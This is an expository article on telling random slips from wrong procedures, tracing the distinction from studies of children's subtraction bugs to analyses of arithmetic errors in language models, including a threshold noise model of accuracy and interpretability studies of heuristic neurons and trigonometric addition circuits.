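# Telling random slips from wrong procedures in the errors of neural networks

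## Slips, bugs and where the distinction comes from

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers (its weights) until its outputs fit the examples. No programmer wrote down the method a trained network uses, so nobody can look it up. When the network gets a long addition wrong, an observer must infer the cause from the question, the wrong answer and the right one. Teachers face the same difficulty with children's arithmetic, and psychologists who studied children's mistakes supplied much of the vocabulary for describing it.

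Two networks that add numbers in different ways can make errors that look alike. One has learned the general procedure, adding column by column with carries, but the parts that run it occasionally fail. The other has learned many rules of thumb, each of which works for some numbers, and together they cover most sums but not all. Both get most sums right and make errors with no visible pattern, so scattered errors alone don't show which kind of network made them. The cause matters because a second attempt or a check on each step may catch an occasional failure, while a network with a gap in its rules is likely to fail on the same sums again.

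### Six subtraction problems

An observer can use more than the number of errors to tell slips from wrong procedures. For example, two solvers might work the same six problems and each get three wrong.

| Problem | Right answer | Consistent solver | Careless solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 − 42 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 73 − 28 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| 64 − 31 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| 90 − 46 | 44 | 56 | 54 |
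| 87 − 35 | 52 | 52 | 51 |

The consistent solver never borrows. In every column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. The careless solver knows how to borrow and does it correctly in 73 − 28 and 52 − 17, but she writes a wrong digit in 64 − 31 and 87 − 35, and in 90 − 46 she borrows a ten and forgets to reduce the 9.

The consistent solver fails on exactly the three problems that require borrowing. Three failures placed at random among six problems would land on those three one time in twenty, so the pattern is some evidence of a wrong procedure. The evidence is weak, though, because borrowing adds operations, and each one gives a solver who only slips occasionally another chance to slip.

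The wrong values are more informative. The smaller-from-larger procedure determines every answer in advance. It gives 55, 45 and 56 on this page, and it would give 43 for 94 − 57, which the solver has not yet seen. A slip that changes one digit of the correct answer 45 can produce eighteen other numbers, only one of which is 55, and writing 56 instead of 44 takes two wrong digits. An observer can estimate how often the careless solver will make mistakes, but can't predict which problem she will miss next or what she will write there.

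Even so, six problems are a small sample. Some schoolchildren borrow a ten but never reduce the neighbouring column. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) includes this error, under the name Borrow-No-Decrement, in a list compiled from pupils' work. It gives the same answers as smaller-from-larger on two of the problems, 55 for 73 − 28 and 45 for 52 − 17, because the units digits in both happen to differ by five. Only 90 − 46 separates the two rules, since Borrow-No-Decrement gives 54 and smaller-from-larger gives 56. The careless solver also wrote 54 for that problem, and only her correct answers to the other two borrowing problems show that she was not following Borrow-No-Decrement.

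### How psychologists separated the two in pupils' work

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) concluded in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure, whereas many teachers assume that children get sums wrong because they follow procedures badly. Their best example is a boy whose teacher thought his arithmetic was random for much of a school year. The researchers thought so too, until they noticed how many ones his answers contained. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other. For 2975 + 1828 he gave 3191. He added 5 and 8 to get 13 and wrote 1, added 7 and 2 and wrote 9, added 9 and 8 to get 17 and wrote 1, then added 2 and 1 and wrote 3. The sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that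 the boy had trouble with word problems as well.

To find such rules by machine, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a program called BUGGY. It represents a skill as a network of sub-procedures, such as finding the difference in a column or borrowing from the next one, and a computer can run the network on any problem. Replacing one sub-procedure with a faulty variant makes the network give the answers that a pupil with that fault would give. Diagnosing a pupil means finding the variant whose answers match the pupil's. In 1978 Brown and Burton reported diagnosing 1,300 pupils from 20,000 test items in this way. They called the faulty variants bugs, after the faults in computer programs. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) reports that Burton's later program, Debuggy, had helped to identify 76 different bugs in subtraction.

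One of them, Borrow-Across-Zero, shows how precise a diagnosis can be. A pupil with this bug skips over a zero when borrowing and takes the ten from the next column. VanLehn points out that such a pupil will answer 98 for 305 − 117, where the right answer is 188, but will correctly answer 198 for 315 − 117, which has no zero to borrow across. Brown and VanLehn require any bug to reproduce the pupil's answers over an entire test, both the problems missed and the digits written. They define slips as cases in which a person does something he or she did not intend.

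Pupils can learn a wrong rule without being careless. VanLehn describes pupils who always borrow from the leftmost column, so they get 166 for 365 − 109 instead of 256. He traces this to textbooks that introduce borrowing only with two-column problems. In those problems, borrowing from the leftmost column is the same as borrowing from the next column to the left, so the examples fit both rules and some children learn the wrong one.

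The case of the boy with too many ones also shows a weakness in the method. A rule that reproduces someone's errors is strong evidence that they are systematic, but failing to find one is weak evidence that they are slips, because the rule may be missing from the catalogue. Debuggy can combine the bugs in its database but cannot generate new ones, so when it could not diagnose a test, people had to look for a pattern in the answers.

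VanLehn therefore looked for a sign of slips that did not depend on the catalogue. He gave pupils two tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between, and each problem on one test had a very similar problem on the other. Unlike a slip, a bug should recur on the matching problem. The next table gives his hand classification of the late third-graders in this experiment, Debuggy's classification of the same data, and Debuggy's results for a larger group of pupils tested once.

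| Finding | By hand | Debuggy, same data | Debuggy, larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 14 | 14 | 98 |
| Slips only, correct method | 61 | 41 | 198 |
| One or more bugs | 34 | 35 | 340 |
| Bugs that changed during the test | 14 | not detectable | not detectable |
| No analysis possible | 11 | 44 | 377 |
| Total | 134 | 134 | 1,013 |

VanLehn's hand analysis found the correct method with slips alone in 46% of cases and a stable bug in 26%. (He refers to 134 students, but his comparison across the two days covers only 67, so the 134 are probably test papers.) The proportions depend on the pupils' age and on the analyst. Early in the third grade, more than half of pupils have bugs. The program Debuggy left a third of the papers unexplained, which VanLehn attributes mainly to their having too many slips. It could not locate slips by comparing twin problems, as a human reader could.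 But VanLehn concedes that, unlike a program, he might hope to find the bugs his theory predicts, and he uses Debuggy's results as his official count of bugs.

### Bugs that change from day to day

Bugs that changed during a test, which have their own row in the table, don't fit the simple contrast between stable bugs and unstable slips. Brown and VanLehn explain them with repair theory. A pupil who has never learned, or has forgotten, part of a procedure will eventually reach an impasse, a step they cannot carry out. Where a computer program would stop, the pupil improvises by skipping the step, applying it to a different column, or going back and trying another branch. This improvisation is called a repair, and a repair that the pupil keeps using shows up as a bug.

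A pupil who cannot yet borrow from zero will have trouble with 507 − 28 (the right answer is 479), because the units column needs a ten and the next digit is 0. If the pupil carries on without reducing the 0, the answer is 489. If the pupil reduces the 5 instead, the answer is 389. Both errors come from the same gap in knowledge, and both are common. VanLehn counts 64 pupils with the bug behind 489 and 42 with the bug behind 389.

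It follows that a pupil might use one repair today and another tomorrow. Brown and VanLehn call this *bug migration*, or *tinkering* if the pupil switches in the middle of a test. VanLehn later uses "migration" for both. Brown and VanLehn had assumed that a child's bug would be as stable as a fault in a program, and they admit that the first data to suggest otherwise met with "shock and disbelief". The evidence was still anecdotal in 1980, but by 1983 VanLehn counted the prediction as an early success, because repair theory had implied this kind of migration before anyone observed it. According to the theory, a pupil should move only among bugs produced by repairs to the same impasse, which distinguishes migration from noise.

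The comparison across the two days partly supports the idea. Of the 67 pupils, 3 made no errors on either test, 32 used a correct method and made only slips, and 3 had the same bugs on both days. Another 12 got stuck at the same places on both days but varied in how they got out, as repair theory predicts. But 13 pupils had impasses on one day that were absent on the other, which the theory does not explain, and the errors of 4 others could not be analysed. VanLehn attributes most of the failures of analysis to the short tests, and suspects that a few children gave up halfway or copied from a neighbour. The 1980 version of the theory was far from a complete account of where bugs come from, since it generated only 21 of the 89 subtraction bugs then on record. Even so, an answer that changes between two attempts may come from a slip, or from a lasting gap that the solver fills differently each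 time.

### Competence and performance

The idea of a slip presupposes that a person can know how to do something and still do it wrong. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky made this a general distinction between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and *performance*, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Performance is subject to limits of memory, lapses of attention and mistakes, so someone who loses track of a long sentence can still know the grammar. VanLehn reports a similar common opinion about arithmetic, that slips are "performance phenomena", part of the noise in human information processing, because experts make them too. A bug, by contrast, is a defect of competence. The distinction is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to credit a solver with a method can blame every failure on performance. The claim that a solver has the method needs separate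 support, such as success on the twin of the failed problem.

### Four sources of error

Slips and bugs do not exhaust the possibilities, and for neural networks two further categories matter as much.

A *slip* is a wrong result from a correct procedure, caused by a part that occasionally fails. For example, the careless solver's answer of 34 for 64 − 31 is a slip. Statistical models of test-taking can include a separate probability for slips.

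A *procedural bug* is a wrong rule in the procedure itself, so it gives predictable wrong answers wherever it applies. Smaller-from-larger is one example, and a solver who has it can carry out every step without a slip.

A *faulty part* is a component of an otherwise correct procedure that is wrong for certain inputs every time. Suppose a solver knows how to borrow but remembers 13 − 8 as 6. She writes 46 for 73 − 28 today and again next week, makes the same error in 63 − 28, and gets the other five problems in the example right. VanLehn counts an error of fact, such as 7 − 3 = 5, as a slip. That is reasonable for a child who knows the fact and misstates it once, but not for a child who has learned it wrong. The line between faulty parts and bugs is not sharp either. In their teaching slides *Models of Arithmetic*, DeVries and Brasoveanu (2013) discuss pupils who always answer N when they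 take a digit N from 0, and ask whether these pupils need practice in column subtraction or in arithmetic facts. Such a pupil writes 56 for 90 − 46, as the consistent solver does, so problems without zeros are needed to tell them apart.

A *heuristic ensemble*, or bag of heuristics, is a collection of many partial rules, each valid for some inputs, whose combined outputs give the answer. For 90 − 46, one rule might favour numbers in the forties, another numbers that end in 4, and a third even numbers. Together they single out 44, though none of them subtracts. Researchers have found neurons in language models that act much like these rules. Where few rules apply or the rules conflict, the answer may be wrong even though no single step caused the error. Such an ensemble could produce exactly the same page of answers as the careless solver. But if nothing in it varies between attempts, it will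 give the same 34 for 64 − 31 every time, and the problems it gets wrong may share a feature unrelated to the number of steps.

### What a language model does when it answers

Most of the evidence on networks comes from language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue a given text. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. Depending on the model, the number 4803 may be one token or several, so tokens may not match the columns of written arithmetic.

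The model produces each token with a *forward pass*, which turns the text so far into lists of numbers and transforms them through a fixed series of layers using the model's weights. The output is the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The weights don't change between passes, so the same text gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between runs on real hardware.

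Chance enters when the program picks a token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives the digit 4 a probability of 90% and the digit 5 a probability of 10%, the program picks 5 one time in ten at temperature 1, about one time in eighty at temperature 0.5, and one time in four at temperature 2. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, here the 4.

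Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. The model reads these steps in later passes and can use them to work out the rest, so a wrong digit in an early step can spoil everything built on it. The chain of thought gives an observer more to examine than the answer alone, although the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

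These mechanics make the word "slip" harder to apply. With the temperature above 0, a model can get a problem right on one run and wrong on the next, like the careless solver on two different days. At temperature 0 that variation disappears, but the model still makes mistakes, some of them scattered across problems with no obvious pattern. The model usually repeats such a mistake when asked the same question in the same words. The mistake may come from a part of the network that handles most numbers well and certain numbers badly, or from an ensemble of rules with a gap at that point, and neither cause involves chance.

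## The view that errors are noise in a correct procedure

A model that gives the same wrong sum every time it is asked the same question may still be following a correct procedure, if the weights that carry out the procedure are slightly off. Whether it gets a question wrong would then depend on the digits in such a complicated way that its failures over thousands of questions would look random. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, turn this idea into a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from the length of the task.

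In slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Raju and Netrapalli give an example of the errors they want to explain. A language model was asked to add 9627541239 and 2928938366, and answered 12556479065. The correct sum is 12556479605, so nine of the eleven digits are right and the other two are swapped. The model's training text almost certainly never contained this pair of numbers together, so a natural conclusion is that the model has learned to add and that something went wrong during the calculation.

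### An ideal network and a slightly wrong copy

Language models are *transformers*, networks whose layers use *attention* to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Attention scores each earlier token, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to average what the tokens contain. To add one column of two long numbers, a network needs a digit from each number and the carry. The other digits should have no influence, but their weights are never exactly zero, so each of them can slightly change the average.

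Raju and Netrapalli imagine an ideal transformer that performs a task such as addition perfectly on every input. Earlier theoretical work shows that such a transformer exists if it has unlimited precision and can write as many intermediate tokens as it needs. They suppose that a real language model working on the task behaves like a copy of the ideal network with small errors in its parameters. They call this copy the *effective model*. It covers only the path from the numbers in the question to the digits of the answer, and leaves out the instructions in the prompt and the details of the chain of thought. The approach comes from physics, where density and viscosity are enough to describe how a liquid flows without modeling its molecules.

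Given the same tokens, the ideal network and the effective model end up with slightly different lists of numbers just before they choose the next token. The difference between the two lists is the error vector. While it is short, the correct token is still the closest match, and the model outputs exactly what the ideal network would. Once it is long enough, a wrong token can win. Four assumptions make this precise:

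1. The effective model has the same architecture as the ideal network, with slightly different parameters.
2. The model outputs a wrong token exactly when the error vector is longer than a fixed threshold, τ.
3. The largest error vector that arises during an answer has q components. Over all possible inputs, each component follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and variance v.
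4. The variance grows with the length of the task, c, as v = σ²c^(2α), where σ and α do not depend on c.

For addition, c is the number of digits in each number, and for a task on a list it is the length of the list. The largest error vector matters because an answer counts as correct only if every token is correct. By using the largest error, Raju and Netrapalli also don't have to assume that steps fail independently. They think that assumption is wrong because the same faulty parameters are used throughout the answer. If the network misrepresents a digit early in the context, the mistake can affect every later step.

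The variance grows with length because attention takes an average over tokens, and a longer task adds more irrelevant tokens, each contributing a small error. The variance grows in proportion to c if the errors are unrelated and partly cancel (α = 1/2), and in proportion to c² if they point the same way and add up (α = 1). Raju and Netrapalli adopt α = 1. There are only ten digits, so a number with a hundred digits contains about ten copies of each, and a network that makes poor use of position will make the same error on every copy.

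This step is the weakest in the derivation. According to the paper's equations, the error that a token contributes is proportional to the weight it already receives, so tokens that the network ignores contribute almost nothing. The error grows with c only if the network attends to many tokens that it should ignore. Raju and Netrapalli say their results suggest it does, but they measured accuracy, not attention. *SepSeq* (2026), which presents a method for processing long numerical inputs, also says that irrelevant tokens dilute the attention that the relevant numbers receive.

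### The accuracy formula

Under these assumptions, the accuracy is the probability that the squares of q bell-curve variables add up to less than τ². With α = 1, this gives

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ².

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The fraction is the standard chi-squared probability.

The parameter r is a noise rate. The average squared length of the error vector is qσ²c², so rc² is that average divided by the squared threshold. A typical error therefore reaches the threshold when c is about 1/√r. The error can point in q directions, and Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as the number of wrong tokens that seriously compete with the correct one. Accuracy falls more steeply when q is larger, because a sum of many squares varies less, relative to its average, than a sum of few.

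The formula is simplest when q = 2. The error vector is then a point on a plane, the threshold is a circle around the centre, and the model fails when the point lands outside the circle. The accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table shows this accuracy for r = 0.0001, alongside that of a model in which each step fails independently with probability 0.46%, a value chosen so that the two curves agree at c = 100.

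| Length c | Threshold formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

If errors are independent, accuracy starts to fall at the first step, whereas the threshold formula predicts a plateau near 100% and then a rapid fall. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the plateau to the model having to output a definite token at each step. If the error is small, the model still writes exactly the right digit and the error disappears, much as digital circuits remove slight disturbances from a signal.

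For very long tasks, the points spread over an area much larger than the circle, and their density inside it is almost uniform. Doubling c doubles the spread in both directions, so only a quarter as many points land inside. With q directions and a general α, the accuracy falls as c^(−αq), which is c^(−2) for q = 2 and α = 1. The main text of the paper gives the exponent as −2αq, which would cut the accuracy to a sixteenth with each doubling. This appears to be a misprint, since the expansion in the appendix agrees with c^(−αq). The c^(−αq) decay is slower than that of independent errors, so the two curves in the table meet again at about c = 1,000, where both are near 1%. Beyond that length, the threshold formula gives the higher accuracy.

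### Eight tasks, three models

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which all write a chain of thought before they answer. They used about 200,000 different prompts, typically 200 for each model at each length, discarded the 1% of outputs that their software could not read, and made their data public. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes both Gemini models, and an award of Google Cloud credits supported the research.

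The simplest task is to write a list in reverse order. In nested linear transformations, the model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by one given number and adds another, with every result between −9 and 9. In the dynamic-programming task, it chooses elements of a list to get the largest sum without choosing two neighbours. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The model writes the first c moves for ten disks, whose labels are shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. The other tasks are decimal addition with and without a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication of 7869 by a number with c digits.

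The next table gives the fitted parameters, with r in ten-thousandths.

| Task | Flash r | Flash q | DeepSeek r | DeepSeek q | Pro r | Pro q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal | 2.67 | 4.2 | 2.27 | 4.2 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Nested linear transformations | 0.96 | 13.9 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Dynamic programming | 1.30 | 11.1 | 3.85 | 4.2 | 1.47 | 13.6 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2.61 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
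| Plain addition | 41.4 | 1.5 | 38.9 | 2.3 | 11 | 0.24 |
| Addition with a prescribed method | 16.9 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 22 | 0.56 |
| Binary addition | 78.4 | 9.5 | 45.0 | 5.2 | 51.6 | 8.1 |
| Multiplication | 220 | 2.5 | 168 | 5.5 | 79 | 4.8 |

For Flash, these values of r mean that a typical error reaches the threshold at about 61 elements in list reversal and about 7 digits in multiplication. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula fits well in every case except Pro on plain addition. They also mention one smaller deviation in list reversal, where Flash makes more errors on short lists than the formula predicts. A threshold model allows almost no errors on short lists, so these errors suggest that there is at least one other source of error.

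The Tower of Hanoi and dynamic programming supply the best evidence for the noise view. In both, the prompt contains a complete algorithm, so the model does not have to discover a method. Accuracy still holds up on short tasks and collapses on long ones. An earlier study of the Tower of Hanoi found the same pattern and attributed it to a collapse of reasoning. But a model that can carry out the instructions for thirty moves has little new to work out for the next hundred. It has a longer text to keep track of, which is why the noise view predicts more errors.

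The values of q are harder to reconcile with the theory. Nested linear transformations have at most 19 possible values at each step, and Raju and Netrapalli point out that the fitted q never exceeds this. But q is 1 for Pro and 14 for Flash on the same task. In binary addition, a digit has only one wrong value, so q should be lower than in decimal addition. For all three models it is higher in binary addition, between 5 and 10. The chain of thought might include other tokens that the models can confuse, but then q would no longer be the number of plausible wrong digits in the answer.

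The choice of α depends on this interpretation of q. The misfit, averaged over all tasks and models, is 0.49 for both α = 1/2 and α = 1, and 0.48 for the best value, α = 0.74. The data therefore do not show whether the errors of different tokens cancel or add up. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which they can interpret as wrong tokens. The results for binary addition weaken that reason.

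### Where the formula failed

On plain addition, Pro's accuracy varied erratically with length and did not follow the formula. The best fit gives a q of 0.24, about a quarter of a direction. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths, so no single effective model describes it.

To test this, they wrote a prompt that never mentions addition and prescribes seven steps, with the result of each written out. The model breaks each number into a list of digits, reverses the lists, pairs the digits, adds each pair, handles the carries, reverses the result and joins it into a number. With this prompt, the accuracy of all three models, including Pro, followed the formula.

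The experiment gives the explanation some support, because if Pro's results had stayed erratic under one prescribed method, a change of algorithm could not have accounted for them. But Raju and Netrapalli proposed the explanation after they saw the failure, and they report no direct evidence of switching, such as different methods in Pro's reasoning at different lengths. The new prompt also made the model write out each digit several times, so it changed more than the consistency of the method. And Pro's fitted q is still only 0.56, which makes little sense as a number of directions.

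Pro might instead use one method at every length and lose its place more easily at some lengths than at others. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models, including Pro, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. They too found that models sometimes do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Most of Pro's errors came from misaligning the two numbers, typically by one digit. The prescribed method would also help if Pro is losing its place, because it makes the model pair the digits explicitly.

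If any misfit can be attributed to a change of algorithm, no result on an ordinary prompt can count against the formula. Only tasks with a known method can test it. A good fit on plain addition, such as Flash's or DeepSeek's, cannot by itself show that the model uses one method throughout.

### Labelling the digits

If errors come from attention to the wrong tokens, a prompt that makes the right tokens easier to find should reduce the errors. Raju and Netrapalli tried this on multiplication. In their ordinary prompt, they told the model to multiply the longer number by each digit of the shorter one and add the results. In the new prompt, they told it to treat each number as a polynomial, with the hundreds digit as the coefficient of x², and to write every coefficient on its own line, labeled with its place. The model then multiplied the polynomials, dealt with the carries and turned the result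 back into a number.

Flash did much better with the new prompt, and better than Pro did with the ordinary one. Its fitted r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. According to the fitted curves, Flash's accuracy on ten-digit numbers rises from 32% to 97%, while Pro's is 72% with the ordinary prompt.

The noise view predicts this result, but the labels were not the only change that could have helped. The new prompt also uses a different algorithm, which collects all the products for one place before handling any carries. It warns the model that copying the digits is error-prone and twice tells it to check carefully. In the addition experiments, a prescribed method without place labels cut r by more than half for Flash and to a quarter for DeepSeek, so written steps may account for much of the gain. Isolating the effect of the labels would require running the polynomial method with and without them, with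 everything else the same. Raju and Netrapalli tried the new prompt only on Flash.

### From a good fit to a correct procedure

The formula assumes a correct procedure, because the effective model is defined as a slightly altered copy of a network that never fails. A good fit could support that assumption only if models with wrong procedures fit worse, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would.

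The formula describes a smooth fall from 100% towards zero, with two free parameters that set where the fall happens and how steep it is. Many other two-parameter curves have the same shape. Raju and Netrapalli do not report how well such curves fit, and they say that a different distribution of errors would lead to a different formula. They reject the independent-error model, saying it does not fit well, but give no figures for its fit. They also point out that their measure of misfit can be used to compare two formulas but not to show whether either is good enough.

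A competing model with a different formula also fits its own data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave language models puzzles that they could solve only by applying a series of moves to a row of items. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 78% on puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% at 30 moves, and below 10% beyond 50. Guo and colleagues also attribute the errors to attention, but in their model the chance of an error rises steadily with each step. If that chance starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, the model predicts accuracies of 77%, 34% and 10% at 10, 30 and 50 moves. Raju and Netrapalli's formula can match the first two figures if q is about 0.9, but it then predicts 22% at 50 moves. The comparison is rough because these puzzles require finding the right moves as well as tracking the items accurately.

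Guo and colleagues also measured one part of their proposed mechanism, the rate at which attention spreads out as the text gets longer. This spreading accounted for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their fit requires. They warn that their fitted parameters calibrate the shape of the curve and do not measure the underlying error rates. The same caution applies to r and q.

The noise in Raju and Netrapalli's model also differs from the noise in a careless pupil's work. The effective model is deterministic, so a given input always produces the same error vector. The bell curve describes how the errors vary from one input to another. Raju and Netrapalli say that temperature plays no role in their analysis, although in practice a random choice early in the chain of thought can change everything after it. The effective model is closer to a solver with faulty parts than to one who slips.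 Because every prompt was different, the experiments cannot show whether a model that fails on a question would fail on it again.

A wrong rule can produce a similar curve. Suppose a solver reverses lists of digits but loses its place whenever any digit occurs more than 15 times. It will correctly reverse every list of up to 15 digits, somewhat fewer than two-thirds of random lists of 100 digits, and no list of more than 150. Its accuracy has a plateau followed by a steep fall, but a fixed rule causes every failure. Counting the digits in the failed lists would soon reveal the bug, but an observer who saw only the accuracy at each length would probably attribute the failures to noise.

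Raju and Netrapalli call their derivation a "physics-style" model rather than a rigorous analysis. They concede that a single threshold is too simple, because an error may lead to a wrong token more easily in some directions than in others, and that they chose the bell curve for simplicity. Their central assumption, that the model behaves like a slightly altered ideal network, is testable in principle. A researcher would run the model on every possible input, about 10^20 sums for two ten-digit numbers, and check whether such a network reproduces the outputs. The test would also require a definition of "slightly", which they do not give. Without one, almost any network of the right shape might qualify.

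r and q may predict how often a model will fail at a given length without showing how it works out its answers. Similarly, water and air obey the same equations of flow with different densities and viscosities, so someone who measures those two quantities can predict the flow but learns very little about the molecules.

The seven-step addition prompt could provide more direct evidence because it makes the model write down the reversed lists, pairs, column sums and carried digits. A reader could find the first wrong entry in each failed sum and check whether the later steps follow correctly, but Raju and Netrapalli scored only the final number.

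## The view that errors come from wrong or partial procedures

The noise view starts from an ideal network and adds small errors to it. Other researchers doubt that an ideal network is the right starting point. They think that language models get most sums right without a general procedure, and make errors on the sums that their substitute method doesn't work for. That method could be a collection of heuristics or a single procedure with a wrong rule. In both cases a model can give a wrong answer while every part works as usual, but the errors from a single wrong rule should be easier to predict.

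### Matching fragments of earlier problems

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this view in *Faith and Fate*, when OpenAI's GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. They drew each problem as a graph of intermediate results, with arrows showing which results are used to calculate others. For 7 × 49, the graph leads from 7 × 9 = 63 to a written 3 and a carried 6, then from 7 × 4 = 28 and the carried 6 to 34, and finally to 343. They argued that a model matches pieces of the graph to pieces that occurred in its training data and strings the results together, instead of working through the graph.

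To test this, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on and much worse on larger ones. Neither training on worked solutions nor training long after accuracy had levelled off changed this. They attribute the successes partly to training problems that contained the same partial computations.

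They also looked at answers that were only partly right. For each digit of the answer, they calculated how much knowing certain input digits reduces the uncertainty about it. In a multiplication, the last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, and the first digits largely determine the first. A model can therefore get both ends of a product right without multiplying the numbers. The models learned these shortcuts, as they had predicted from this calculation.

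The failure on larger problems is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger problems also have more steps at which an error can occur. Dziri and colleagues proposed accumulating errors as a second hypothesis alongside fragment matching. They also suggested that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks, but a later result counts against this. On one of their tasks, a dynamic-programming problem, GPT-3 failed on lists longer than the ones it was trained on, which had at most five numbers. Raju and Netrapalli later tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same problem with the algorithm in its prompt, and their fitted formula puts its accuracy above 99% for lists of 50.

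### A circuit made of partial rules

More direct evidence for partial rules comes from examining the network's internals. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four openly available models: Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They gave the models bare problems such as 226 − 68 =, with numbers small enough for the answer to be a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass, with no written steps.

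The researchers first looked for the parts of the network that affect its answer, using a method called *activation patching*. They run the model on one problem, say 21 + 17, and store each part's activations, the numbers it computes. They then run it on 226 − 68, but replace one part's activations with the stored ones. If the probability of 158 falls or that of 38 rises, that part affects the answer. Repeating this for every part gives a map of the computation, called a circuit.

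In the smaller Llama model, a few attention components copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. The *multi-layer perceptrons*, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, then do the rest of the computation. Each contains thousands of *neurons*, which are single numbers that are large for some inputs and small for others. When a neuron is large, it adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state, which can raise the scores of particular output tokens.

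When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. This figure is based on how close the correct answer's score comes to the highest score, not on accuracy, so it can be high even when a wrong number scores slightly higher. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, 1.5% of the total, were enough for a similar result.

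Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another is active when the result ends in 8. For 226 − 68, together they give the highest scores to 158, 168 and 178, and adding a neuron for results with a 5 in the tens place would put 158 ahead. Other neurons respond to a property of only one of the input numbers, such as being even, and pass this information to later layers. The contributions add up, so no neuron needs a carry from another, as a column does in written arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of neurons a "bag of heuristics".

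They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule from a list they had drawn up by inspection. A neuron counted as a match if the rule applied to at least 60% of the problems that activated it most. This threshold is strict for a narrow rule but lenient for a broad one. A rule such as "the first number is even" covers half of all problems, so a neuron that responded at random would already reach about 50%.

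Switching neurons off gives stronger evidence. Without the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell to 56% on average on additions the rule applied to, compared with 86% on other additions. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the problem, brought accuracy close to zero. These neurons clearly help produce right answers.

There is much less evidence for the explanation of wrong answers. The smaller Llama model got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, and Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that it solved with 50 that it missed. On average, more rules applied to the missed problems, contrary to their first suspicion that too few did. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly higher for the solved problems. The researchers conclude that the model fails mainly because its rules promote the right answer too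 weakly. But the model gives a wrong answer only if that answer scores higher than the right one, and their comparison leaves out the support for wrong answers.

### A trigonometric method in the same models

For a neuron to be active when the result lies between 150 and 180, an earlier part of the network must already have combined the two numbers, at least roughly, because the result does not appear in the input. If that part uses a general method, the neuron might help read off the answer rather than implement a rule of thumb.

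Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found signs of such a method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the Llama models above. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, the internal representation of a number resembles a set of clock dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions, plus a linear component that grows with the number. To add 47 and 38 on the ten-position dial, the hand turns 7 positions from 0 and then 8 more. It stops at 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the hundred-position dial, the hand reaches 85. Neighbouring numbers are close together on the large dial, and the small dials help to distinguish them.

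To check that GPT-J uses these dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with the dial pattern for another number. This shifted the output towards the new sum about 86% as strongly as inserting the model's real activations did. The dials for the sum itself appear in the middle layers at the last position, and the later layers turn them into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles, and they concede that the method may be one of several the model combines, especially in Llama 3.1, where the evidence is weaker.

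The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active when the result ends in 8 could implement one of many independent rules, or it could respond to one position of the ten-position dial. The accounts differ on whether the network forms a general representation of the sum before these neurons act.

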